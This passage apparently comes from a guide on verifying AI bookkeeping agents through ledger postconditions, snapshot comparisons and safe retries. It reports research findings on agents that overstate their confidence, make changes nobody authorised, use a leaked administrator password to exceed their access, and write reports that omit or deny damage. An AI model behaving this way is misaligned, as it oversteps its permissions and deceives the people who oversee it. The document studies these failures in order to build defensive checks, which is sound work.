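A model's confidence doesn't reliably become more accurate as it works either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and Anthropic's Sonnet models became more so as they went on. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so late in a run both kinds looked likely to succeed. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting an answer than after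 their first step. GPT-4o, the only model that became much less overconfident, was the weakest at the tasks.

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimates fell almost together in successful and failed runs, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. A supervisor who stopped a month-end close whenever the agent's confidence fell this way would stop good and bad runs alike.

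These experiments used hard programming tasks and models that now have successors. Rabanser and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 15 released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks closer to bookkeeping. These included 26 customer-service tasks from an airline benchmark, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds, and 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

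This is the best evidence that the problem is shrinking, and the large gaps in the table may not apply to current models. But calibration, which measures how well confidence matches accuracy on average, has improved more than discrimination, which a team needs to find particular errors. Each model's discrimination score is also based on few failures, since there were only 26 airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that faulty answer keys can make agents look overconfident. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, 24 of which contained errors. Calibration scores rose when they left these tasks out, because an agent that confidently did the right thing was no longer penalized for it. A company that measures its agent's calibration against its own past entries has the same problem if those entries contain mistakes.

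*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search, which return noisy evidence, systematically make agents overconfident. An agent that looks up how to treat a chargeback may therefore become more confident in its entry even when the page it found doesn't apply.

In the programming experiments, the reviewer could open the program and see the change. An accounting agent that sees only the software's response must also estimate whether the change was made, so good results on code would not establish how well it knows the state of a ledger.

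### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers grade models in a way that encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

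The airline and retail benchmark from the previous section creates the same incentive. Because it grades only the final database, an agent that fails and admits it gets the same zero as one that fails and claims success. If developers train models to do well on tests like this, the training doesn't reward honest reports of failure. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect overconfidence, but they don't measure how much of it this grading causes.

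"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring a correct answer as 1 point, an abstention as 0, and a wrong answer as a loss of t/(1 − t) points. Answering then beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An agent that is 80% sure which invoice a deposit belongs to would expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from making the match, so it should leave the deposit for a person. This scoring suits bookkeeping, where an unmatched deposit takes somebody a few minutes to resolve and a wrong match may stay hidden for months.

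The penalty works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, which is much like setting a confidence threshold of 50%. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts.

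Feedback helped some models. After seeing the results of its earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the new ones, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Where profits rose, it was mostly because the model accepted fewer contracts, not because it got better at choosing them. Showing a bookkeeping agent its past mistakes could similarly make it refer more entries to staff without making it much better at identifying which entries are wrong.

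### Asking the same model again

A model can remain overconfident after reviewing its own work. In Kaddour and colleagues' test of ordinary self-review, confidence estimates were still between 34 and 55 points too high. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often make it worse.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped more. In one task where the change failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and estimated an 85% chance that it would work. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that another part of the program would drop the new field, and estimated 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed changes rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

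A lower estimate isn't necessarily a better one, though. When most attempts fail, a reviewer that subtracts 12 points from every estimate will be better calibrated without finding any bugs. This is roughly what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 0.11 on successful changes and 0.12 on failed ones, with no improvement in AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower calibration error for GPT by rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the known results, which gave 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug-finding.

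The instruction seems to have made the other two models' estimates somewhat more informative. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.18 on failures and 0.05 on successes, and Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08. The gap between failures and successes is not statistically significant for either model, so the improvement is promising but unproven. Even if it is real, it left nearly half of the failed changes with high confidence.

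### Asking another model

A company could instead ask a model from a different developer, hoping that it makes different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the two models are wrong together. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of wrong entries. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

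Here p is the share of wrong entries that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same entries. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Of the 100 wrong entries in the earlier example, five or six would get past both models, compared with ten for one model alone and one under simple multiplication, which assumes the reviewers are independent.

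The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

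The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula because it describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both are wrong. A company can estimate that rate by giving both reviewers a set of entries it knows to be wrong. In the example above, the reviewers would agree on 91% of those entries, either both catching the error or both missing it. Independent reviewers with the same miss rate would agree on 82%. Dividing the excess agreement by the maximum possible excess, (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), gives the original ρ of 0.5.

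Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend this calculation to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option. They used the resulting similarity measure to study nine AI judges, which scored 39 other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model deserves a higher score and may also resemble a good judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still significant for every judge.

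The judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge inflates scores by marking a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. A reviewer that would also have put processor fees under office supplies would approve the misplaced 290.00 for the same reason.

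Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both papers rely mainly on exam questions and old models, and neither tests journal entries. The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in law. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

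However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, so requiring agreement may be a better way to use several reviewers. If a company accepted an answer only when all 15 models agreed, it would accept a wrong one on at most 1.6% of the questions, because on each of the others at least one model was right. Staff would have to settle every disagreement, though, and there might be many.

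Agreement between models does not guarantee that they are correct either. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed. Before the tasks began, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When instructed to find bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Shared predictions were more reliable when the models disagreed more often, but most were still wrong.

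Different models can also make the same mistake because they are given the same material. Two reviewers that see only the agent's transcript can both miss an unapproved draft, even if their training was very different.

### Using confidence to order the review

The best argument for asking a model how confident it is in each entry is that its answers can be useful without being accurate. A team with time to check only 1,000 of 10,000 entries has to choose which ones, and confidence helps if it puts the wrong entries somewhat earlier in the queue than chance would. Barkan and colleagues found that most of their models could do better than chance, despite being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues report improved discrimination on airline tasks, which also supports this argument.

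Checking the entries with the lowest confidence first helps only modestly at the levels Kaddour and colleagues measured. Claude's best AUROC from a single estimate was 0.64. Suppose an agent with that score posts 10,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong, and staff check the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. If the confidence scores for right and wrong entries form two bell curves of equal width, staff would find about 22 of the errors, compared with about 10 in a random selection of 1,000. About 78 errors would remain among the 9,000 entries the agent was more confident about, so treating those entries as cleared would be a mistake.

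To order a review queue, a team should choose the confidence measure that ranks entries best, even if its percentages are wrong. Kaddour and colleagues tried taking the higher of the estimates made before and after each attempt. For GPT, this produced the best ranking of any method they tested, with an AUROC of 0.68, but also the worst overconfidence, at 44 percentage points too high. If the team has confirmed the outcomes of enough past entries in the ledger, it can correct the percentages by rescaling them. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the queue, so it can't reveal errors that the ranking missed.

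A queue of this kind also contains only the entries the agent reported making. If the agent overlooked a payout, the queue has no entry or confidence score for it. To find the omission, somebody has to check the payouts in the processor's file or the bank statement against the ledger.

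## Turning a claim of success into a test of the ledger

A program can check the ledger against the processor's file only if somebody has told it what a correct entry looks like. Software engineers call that description a postcondition, a statement about the records that must be true if an action succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) expresses it as a function C(S'), where S' is the state of the records after the action. C(S') is 1 if S' correctly reflects all the expected effects of the action, and 0 otherwise. The agent's report is not an input to the function, so its wording cannot change the result.

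In one example, an agent records an invoice. The postcondition has three parts: a row for the invoice exists, the row has the requested invoice number, and its amount matches the request.

Somebody should write the postcondition for the June payout before the agent starts. The payout's identifier, currency, date and amounts come from the processor's file, the legal entity from the request, and the account for processing fees from the company's accounting policy. Someone who writes the test afterwards can easily rely on the agent's explanation instead. If the agent charged the fee to office supplies and gave a plausible reason, that person might list office supplies as the expected account, and the wrong entry would pass.

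Sometimes the documents don't show what the entry should be. For example, two entities in a group may each expect 9,710.00 on the same day, and the request may not specify which payout to record. The correct postcondition is then that the ledger stays unchanged until the agent has asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks, counts any change to the records before a clarifying question as a violation. Eleven models broke this rule in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, although they had been instructed to ask.

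### The payout test

The program first searches the ledger for the processor's payout identifier and requires exactly one entry. Searching for the journal number in the agent's report would find only that entry and miss a second copy. The program counts drafts too, because a manager could later approve a duplicate draft.

It is easy to check that an entry exists and forget to count how many there are. The success conditions published by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues check that the invoice row exists, but not that the agent performed each action only once. In their simulation with the most frequent faults, an agent that simply retried after errors met the success condition in 96% of 25 invoice runs and repeated a side effect in 76%. At least 18 of the 25 runs therefore met the condition despite a repeated side effect.

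Next, the program checks that the entry is posted and that it is in the right company's books, in the right currency and in June. It then checks that the lines have the expected accounts, sides and amounts, and that there are no extra lines. Checking the sides matters because an entry with every debit and credit swapped has the right accounts and amounts but moves every balance the wrong way.

If the lines match and the expected lines were right, total debits will equal total credits. Running the balance check on the expected lines before the agent starts is still useful because it catches typing errors in the test. If the fee is typed as 209.00 instead of 290.00, for example, the debits come to 9,919.00 and the credits to 10,000.00.

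The last two conditions are that the clearing account falls by 10,000.00 and that nothing else changes. Checking them requires a snapshot of the ledger taken before the agent started. Because that snapshot is fixed in advance, the result still depends only on S'.

```
# Before the agent acts
expected_lines = [                        # in any order
    (Cash,             debit,   9710.00),
    (Processing fees,  debit,    290.00),
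    (Clearing account, credit, 10000.00)
]
before = snapshot(ledger)

# After the agent has finished
function C(after):
    matches = entries in after with payout_id "PO-0630"   # drafts too
    if count(matches) != 1: return false
    entry = matches[0]

    return entry.status   == "posted"
       and entry.company  == "Shop Ltd"
       and entry.currency == "USD"
       and entry.period   == "June"
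       and entry.lines    == expected_lines
       and total_debits(entry) == total_credits(entry)
       and balance(before, Clearing account)
           - balance(after, Clearing account) == 10000.00
       and changes(before, after) == [added: entry]
```

The function `changes` compares everything that people and agents can enter, including journal entries, supplier details and settings. It leaves out account balances, which the software calculates from the entries. A working version should also record which condition failed, because a missing entry and a duplicate need different repairs.

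The program may also fail to reach a verdict, for example because nobody saved the snapshot or a query failed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compares full copies of a database from before and after each run, and if the final copy is missing, it stops with an error instead of giving a verdict. The payout test should do the same, since a check that didn't run is easy to mistake for one that found nothing. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also let their checks return "unknown", mainly for updates that take time to appear.

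### What weaker tests let through

Many tests of agents cover only part of this list. An existence test checks whether the ledger contains an entry with the payout's identifier. A balancing test checks whether that entry's debits equal its credits. A completeness test compares every field and line of the entry with the expected values. The table shows the results of these tests and the full payout test on several versions of the June entry.

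| What the agent left in the ledger | Existence | Balancing | Completeness | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry with no lines | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Only the cash line | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 9,710.00 debited to cash and credited to revenue | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The fee charged to office supplies | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The correct entry, posted twice | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
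| The correct entry, plus an unrelated invoice marked as paid | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The correct entry | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The existence test passes every row, including the entry with missing fields. The balancing test passes the empty entry because zero equals zero.

The entry that credits revenue is the most dangerous of these because so much of it looks right. It balances and has the payout's identifier, and the cash account agrees with the bank. But the clearing account still holds 10,000.00, the fee is missing, and revenue includes 9,710.00 of the June sales twice. Profit is too high by 10,000.00, which is the extra revenue plus the missing fee. The books still balance because the clearing account overstates assets by the same amount.

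Language models sometimes produce entries that balance but are wrong. For Modern Treasury's *How Well Do LLMs Know Double-Entry Accounting?*, an engineer at the company asked six models to design accounts and write transactions for two digital wallets and two payroll services, then graded the results by hand. Sixteen results balanced, but four of those had wrong entries, all for payroll. Claude Opus 4.5 treated money that employers had paid in as money the employers owed, which would have driven the account's balance below zero. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, added up the wages correctly but assigned every employee to the first employer. The sample is tiny and Modern Treasury sells ledger software, but anyone can see the errors in the published outputs.

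Testing only the choice of account would also overstate how well an agent performs. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports on a vendor's benchmark in which a model could score 92% at picking the right account for a bank charge but only 30 to 40% at writing a complete multi-line journal entry.

### Changes nobody asked for

The second-to-last row in the table shows a correct entry with an unwanted extra change, which only a comparison of the whole ledger before and after will find. AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, checks for such changes by comparing the apps' databases at the start and end of a run. The run fails if the agent changed something the task didn't call for, even if it also did what the user wanted.

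*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) sets out the rule in a form that carries over easily to accounting. Its agents work in copies of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar. A program compares snapshots from before and after each run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records. The task writer lists the expected differences, with the table, the values and the number of records. If there is any other difference, the agent fails the task and scores zero, however much of the task it completed. The only exceptions are differences confined to fields on a short ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

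For the June payout, the expected difference is one new journal entry with three lines, and nothing deleted or modified. The test would fail an agent that also edited a May entry or created a second record for the processor. It would also catch a second copy of the payout with a mistyped identifier, which the search for "PO-0630" would miss.

Such extra changes are common enough to be worth testing for. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made a change the user hadn't authorised. Excluding the ambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent commits a violation if it also comments on the linked internal ticket. An agent that records a payout and then marks a related invoice as paid without being asked would make the same mistake.

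The agent's report is a poor way to learn about these changes. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models maintenance tasks on nine kinds of database. In at least a fifth of the trials that did damage, nobody could have learned about the damage from the agent, usually because it ran out of turns before writing a report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write omitted or denied the change.

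Comparing snapshots misses any change that the agent makes and then undoes. For example, an agent could reopen the closed books for May and then close them again. Counting writes would reveal this. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) does so with counters that AppWorld keeps for each table, which rise whenever a write adds, updates or removes a row. The study altered correct runs by repeating a call, then used the counters to check whether the repeat had taken effect. But counters don't record values, and the study left unconfirmed 33 cases in which AppWorld's tests passed an altered run whose write counts had not changed. A ledger test can catch both undone changes and changed values by comparing snapshots and also reading the accounting software's audit log, which lists each change with its time and user.

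Benchmarks give each run its own copy of the ledger, but in a live ledger, staff may post other entries while the agent works. The clearing account may then not fall by exactly 10,000.00, and the snapshots will differ for legitimate reasons. The company can give the agent its own login and apply the last two conditions only to changes made under that login. However, the test may then miss indirect effects, such as a tax line that the software adds automatically under a system user. Running the agent on a copy of the ledger first would show whether it triggers any of these effects.

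### Trying the test on wrong ledgers

A faulty test can pass an agent that did nothing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, carries out the correct solution to find the expected result, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it reads the score immediately, but the researchers' software scored each run again afterwards, when the database already held the correct solution. They confirmed the fault with an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye. It passed the database check under the old code but not under the repaired code.

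Before relying on the payout test, the company can take the same precaution by putting each wrong entry from the table into a copy of the ledger and confirming that the test rejects it. The test should also reject an untouched ledger and accept one with the correct entry.

Trying a test on wrong ledgers reveals only the gaps that somebody thought to look for. In a planned analysis, Kaya and colleagues compared how much attempted damage varied between databases with how much it varied between models, and at first found a ratio of 4.1. Their measure had missed updates in two types of database, and including them lowered the ratio to between 2.5 and 2.9. A ledger test would have a similar gap if it compared journal entries but not suppliers' bank details, where an unwanted change could send the next payment to the wrong account.

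### When the test has the wrong rule

A test can run correctly and still enforce a bad policy. If the person who wrote the payout test thought processing fees belonged in office supplies, the test would reject the correct entry and pass the misplaced one every month. An accountant should therefore approve the expected accounts and treatments, and review them when the processor changes its fees or the company changes its policy. One review covers every payout that uses the rule, so any mistake affects all of them.

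Kaya and colleagues' results depended heavily on what they counted as damage. They included any lasting loss of protected records, even records in a backup copy of the orders table. In one task, they told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In 215 of the 392 trials with lasting losses, only that copy was lost. On MySQL, the share of trials with a loss fell from 15% to 7% when they counted only original records. It is debatable whether an agent that follows such an instruction has made a mistake, and comparing databases cannot settle the question.

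A test can also be too strict. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer with a family emergency whose ticket could not be cancelled or changed. The agent correctly refused both requests and offered a new booking for $186, which the airline's rules allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulated conversation ended before the agent could make the booking. The test required an unchanged database, so the run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

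Accounting has many such legitimate alternatives. The engineer at Modern Treasury graded by hand because automatic tests would have rejected valid ways of setting up the accounts. For the June payout, separate entries for the cash and the fee would produce the right balances, but the test would reject them. The company can require a single entry, which keeps the test simple. Or it can add up all entries with the payout's identifier and compare the totals for each account, but that test would also pass an agent that posted a wrong entry, then reversed and replaced it. The company would also need a policy on whether to accept such corrections.

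### A correct ledger reached the wrong way

An agent can break the rules and still leave the ledger correct. Cao and colleagues examined customer-service runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that the airline and retail benchmark had marked as successful. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent had followed the company's policies, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it did, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The share of successful runs with at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3.

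In one of these runs, a customer wanted a refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent put $2,580 on the customer's gift card without asking. The expected database state also had the gift card, so the run passed.

The range needs some care because it depends on an AI judge. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with about 94 to 95% of them. In a random check of 150 of the judge's findings, agreement was 89%, so most of the findings seem sound. But reading only the flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 served as the judge for some of its own runs. Only 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline runs involved a breach of policy in what the agent did or decided. The others had problems such as misquoted rules and unanswered questions. The figures are good evidence that violations can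 occur even when the final database is correct, but they don't give a rate of unauthorised transactions.

Kaya and colleagues found a more serious kind of violation without relying on a judge. They gave agents limited access and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly to make a change that its own login didn't allow. The accounting equivalent would be an agent approving its own payout entry with a manager's login, with the cash, fees and clearing accounts all still correct.

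Some procedures leave records that a program can check. The payout test could require that a person other than the preparer approved the entry, that the approval came before the posting, and that nobody reopened a closed month. *MANTRA* (2026) turns written manuals into similar checks on the order of an agent's actions, such as whether it changed a record too early. None of the six models it tested reached very high compliance. Once written, these checks need no AI judge, but a log doesn't show whether a manager read the entry before approving it. An approval also looks genuine if an agent made it with the manager's password.

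### Estimates and accruals

The June payout is an easy case because the processor's file gives every amount. Other month-end entries need judgement, so nobody can write down the one correct amount in advance. An accrual, for example, records a cost that the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. Accountants also have to estimate how much customers will never pay and how long a machine will last.

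A program can still test much of the entry. Suppose an agent accrues 1,200.00 for June's electricity and says it based the amount on the average of the last three monthly bills. The program can find the bills (1,150.00, 1,210.00 and 1,240.00), recompute the average, and check that the entry debits electricity expense and credits a liability in June. If the company's practice is to reverse accruals at the start of the next month, the program can check for one reversal dated 1 July. It can look for omissions by listing every supplier that bills monthly and has neither a June bill nor a June accrual.

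Someone still has to judge whether the average is a sensible basis. If the company opened a second warehouse in June, all of these checks would pass and the estimate would still be too low. The test should therefore send the amount and its basis to an accountant instead of marking the entry as correct. It can also flag amounts that fall outside a set range, such as 20% above or below last year's figure, but an amount inside the range isn't necessarily right.

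The July bill provides a partial check. If it shows that June's electricity cost 1,450.00, the accrual was 250.00 too low. The accountant may still have judged well, because the estimate only has to be fair given what the company knew when it closed the books. But if the estimates are too low month after month, the company should change the method.

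## Reading the ledger back when writes are delayed, partial or repeated

The payout test works only if its query shows what the ledger holds. Just after a write, the query may not show this because the entry has not arrived yet, the query reads an old copy of the ledger, or part of the work is missing. If the agent responds by posting the payout again, it can introduce an error into a correct ledger.

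### Why an acknowledgement isn't enough

The general principle comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper on computer networks. In its main example, a program copies a file from computer A to computer B. A disk can misread the file, software on either computer can miscopy it, the network can drop or repeat a piece, and either computer can crash. Checks inside the network catch only the network's errors. So the program at B reads the copy back from B's disk, computes a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data change) and sends it to A for comparison.

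The program needs this final check however reliable the network is, because only the final check covers every step. A better network only reduces the number of repeated transfers. According to the end-to-end argument, only the applications at the two ends know enough to confirm that the job is done. Programmers at M.I.T. learned this when they relied on a network that checked data on each link but not inside the gateways between links. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and the owners of the damaged files had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

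The same paper describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement when a message reached its destination. Applications had little use for it, since they needed to know whether the other computer had acted on the message. A success code from accounting software can likewise mean only that a request was received. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* describes services that return "200 OK", the standard web code for success, after placing a request in a queue. If the program that processes the queue has stopped, the request isn't carried out.

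How far a check must go depends on the claim. The general ledger is enough to check "payout recorded", but "payout received" has to be checked against the bank's records. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a bank's audits catch both withdrawals from the wrong account and faults in the underlying database. Similarly, checking the June payout against the ledger can catch errors in the agent's work, the accounting software and the connection between them.

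### Four ways a write can go wrong

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues sort these failures into four types. The simplest is a timeout after dispatch. The agent sends the payout entry, waits 30 seconds and gets no reply. The software may have posted the entry or dropped the request, or it may still be working on it, and the agent gets the same timeout in each case.

With delayed visibility, the software posts the entry, but the agent's next query doesn't show it yet. Engineers call this a stale read. The agent may conclude that the posting failed even though the ledger is already correct.

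A job that only partly succeeded is harder to fix by repeating it. If the agent records the cash and the fee separately and only the cash entry goes through, repeating the whole job doubles cash to 19,420.00 and leaves the clearing account with a credit balance of 9,710.00. The agent should instead post only the fee. Batches of invoices have the same problem. Apideck's *Xero — Accounting API*, a guide to connecting with the accounting system Xero, warns that a batch that times out may have created some or all of its invoices without returning their identifiers. It advises listing the invoices before retrying.

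In a conflicting update, someone else changes the books after the agent reads them but before it writes. For instance, the agent finds no entry for the payout, a colleague posts one by hand, and the agent then posts another. Checking immediately before the write shortens the gap but doesn't remove it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a PostgreSQL database with infrastructure tasks such as promoting a data snapshot. When they forced another program's change into the gap, checking and then writing as two steps led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as not checking at all.

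A conditional write removes the gap between the check and the change by making them a single database operation. For the payout, the instruction would be to post the entry only if June is open and the ledger has no entry for PO-0630. Conditional writes made no unsafe changes under the conditions that Zheng and colleagues had declared. But they stopped none of the five additional hazards that those conditions left out, so the method's safety depends on how complete the list of conditions is.

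Many systems instead reject a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This is safe but blocks many legitimate writes, because any edit changes the version, even a spelling correction. In the PostgreSQL tests, version checks blocked 80% of harmless writes. They were also unreliable when the model supplied the version number, since some models gave a different number from the one they had seen. The software that performed the read should keep that number itself.

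### What the query can see

Large systems often keep one primary database, which accepts changes, and several replicas, which copy those changes and answer queries. A replica may be seconds or minutes behind. A cache, which stores recent answers to save time, can also return the ledger as it stood before the write. Search indexes have the same problem, because many systems update them separately. A read-back should therefore query the primary database and bypass any cache. If only a replica is available, the checker needs to know how current it is. If it is current to 10:00, an empty result can't rule out an entry posted at 10:01.

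The best evidence on how agents handle such delays comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft study of 25,930 simulated tasks. Nine models worked with services such as billing, email and a database while Li's software caused timeouts and other faults. A program then compared their work with a record of every action that had taken effect. When an action had succeeded but the response was lost, agents that checked before repeating it still created duplicates 13.4% of the time if the query could return out-of-date results, compared with 0.8% if the results were up to date.

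An unreliable query can be worse than none. Across several kinds of fault, the six strongest models duplicated 13% of actions when they had no way to look them up, compared with 31% when they had a lagging query and 28% when they had an up-to-date one. Without a query, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. With a query, they took an empty result to mean that the action hadn't gone through. The up-to-date query did little better because in some tests the original request was still running and its entry had not yet reached the ledger.

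A status can also mean different things in different systems. "Pending" usually describes something that has started but isn't final, such as a journal awaiting approval or a deposit the bank hasn't yet confirmed. "Posted" means the item counts in the balance of the system that shows it, so an entry posted in the ledger is not evidence that the bank has posted the deposit. "Settled" normally means the money has finished moving between the institutions.

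The bank adds its own delay. If the processor sent a payout on 30 June and the bank credited it on 2 July, a query of the bank account on 1 July would not find the deposit. That result would neither contradict nor confirm the ledger. The company needs to know the usual delay for each bank and processor, including weekends and holidays, before it can treat a missing deposit as an error.

### True, false and unknown

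The payout check needs the "unknown" result that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow, because a check limited to true and false would have to return false for a missing entry even when the entry may be about to appear. "True" means the ledger satisfies the whole postcondition. "False" means there is definite evidence against it, such as two entries or one with the wrong account. The check returns "unknown" if the query fails, or if the result is empty while a request might still be running or the query might be stale.

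*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examines what an agent can do after a timeout followed by an empty result. The table applies that analysis to the payout and shows how many entries the ledger would eventually hold. It includes idempotency keys, identifiers that let the software recognise a repeated request.

| Agent's next step | Request ended without posting | Request still running | Entry posted but not visible |
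|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Posts again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't tell which column applies, so it shouldn't choose an action that is right in only one of them. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the key makes repeating the request harmless or there is authoritative evidence that the original request has ended and changed nothing. A retry without either may leave the ledger correct by luck.

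Waiting helps if the company knows how long a request can remain active. The earliest time at which an empty result is conclusive is:

time the request was sent + longest processing time + longest query delay

Suppose the agent sends the entry at 10:00:00, the software cancels any request that it hasn't finished within two minutes, and the replica can be one minute behind. A query after 10:03:00 that finds nothing is good evidence that the request failed. If the agent gets a timeout at 10:00:30 and waits only one minute for the replica, it will query at 10:01:30, when the original request could still succeed. Li found agents making this mistake in tests where the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In those tests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then repeated the action created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had measured their wait from the error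 message and allowed only for the query's delay.

If there is no limit on how long a request can take to process, no amount of checking the ledger can tell the agent whether it is safe to post again. Li gives a short proof. Suppose the request has failed in one case and is still waiting in a queue in another. The agent sees the same timeout and the same empty ledger in both, so if it would eventually post again in the first case, it will also do so in the second when the queue is slow enough. The original request will then create a duplicate when it is processed. An agent that never posts again avoids this, but a failed payout then stays unrecorded until somebody intervenes.

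Li also measured the effects of longer waits. When the delay was always 90 seconds, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate if software made them wait two minutes before checking and retrying, but only 43% if they waited one minute. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a limit of five minutes gave 67% and a limit of an hour gave 84%, but with the longer limit tasks took 50 minutes on average. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will be too short for some requests if the delay has no maximum.

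An unknown result should become an exception once waiting longer is unlikely to settle it, or when the books have to close. For a ledger entry, that might be a few minutes after the request, and for a bank deposit, a few business days. The exception should keep the word "unknown" and include the time of the request, its key and the last query result. If the agent reports the unknown result as a failure, the next person may reasonably post the payout again.

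### How one lost response doubles the payout

A lost response can create a duplicate entry even when the agent and the accounting software otherwise work correctly. For example, the agent sends the right entry for the June payout and the software posts it, but the connection drops before the response arrives. The agent assumes the entry wasn't posted and sends it again.

| Event | What the agent sees | Cash | Processing fees | Clearing account |
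|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the first request | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000.00 debit |
| The software posts the entry | A timeout | 9,710.00 | 290.00 | 0.00 |
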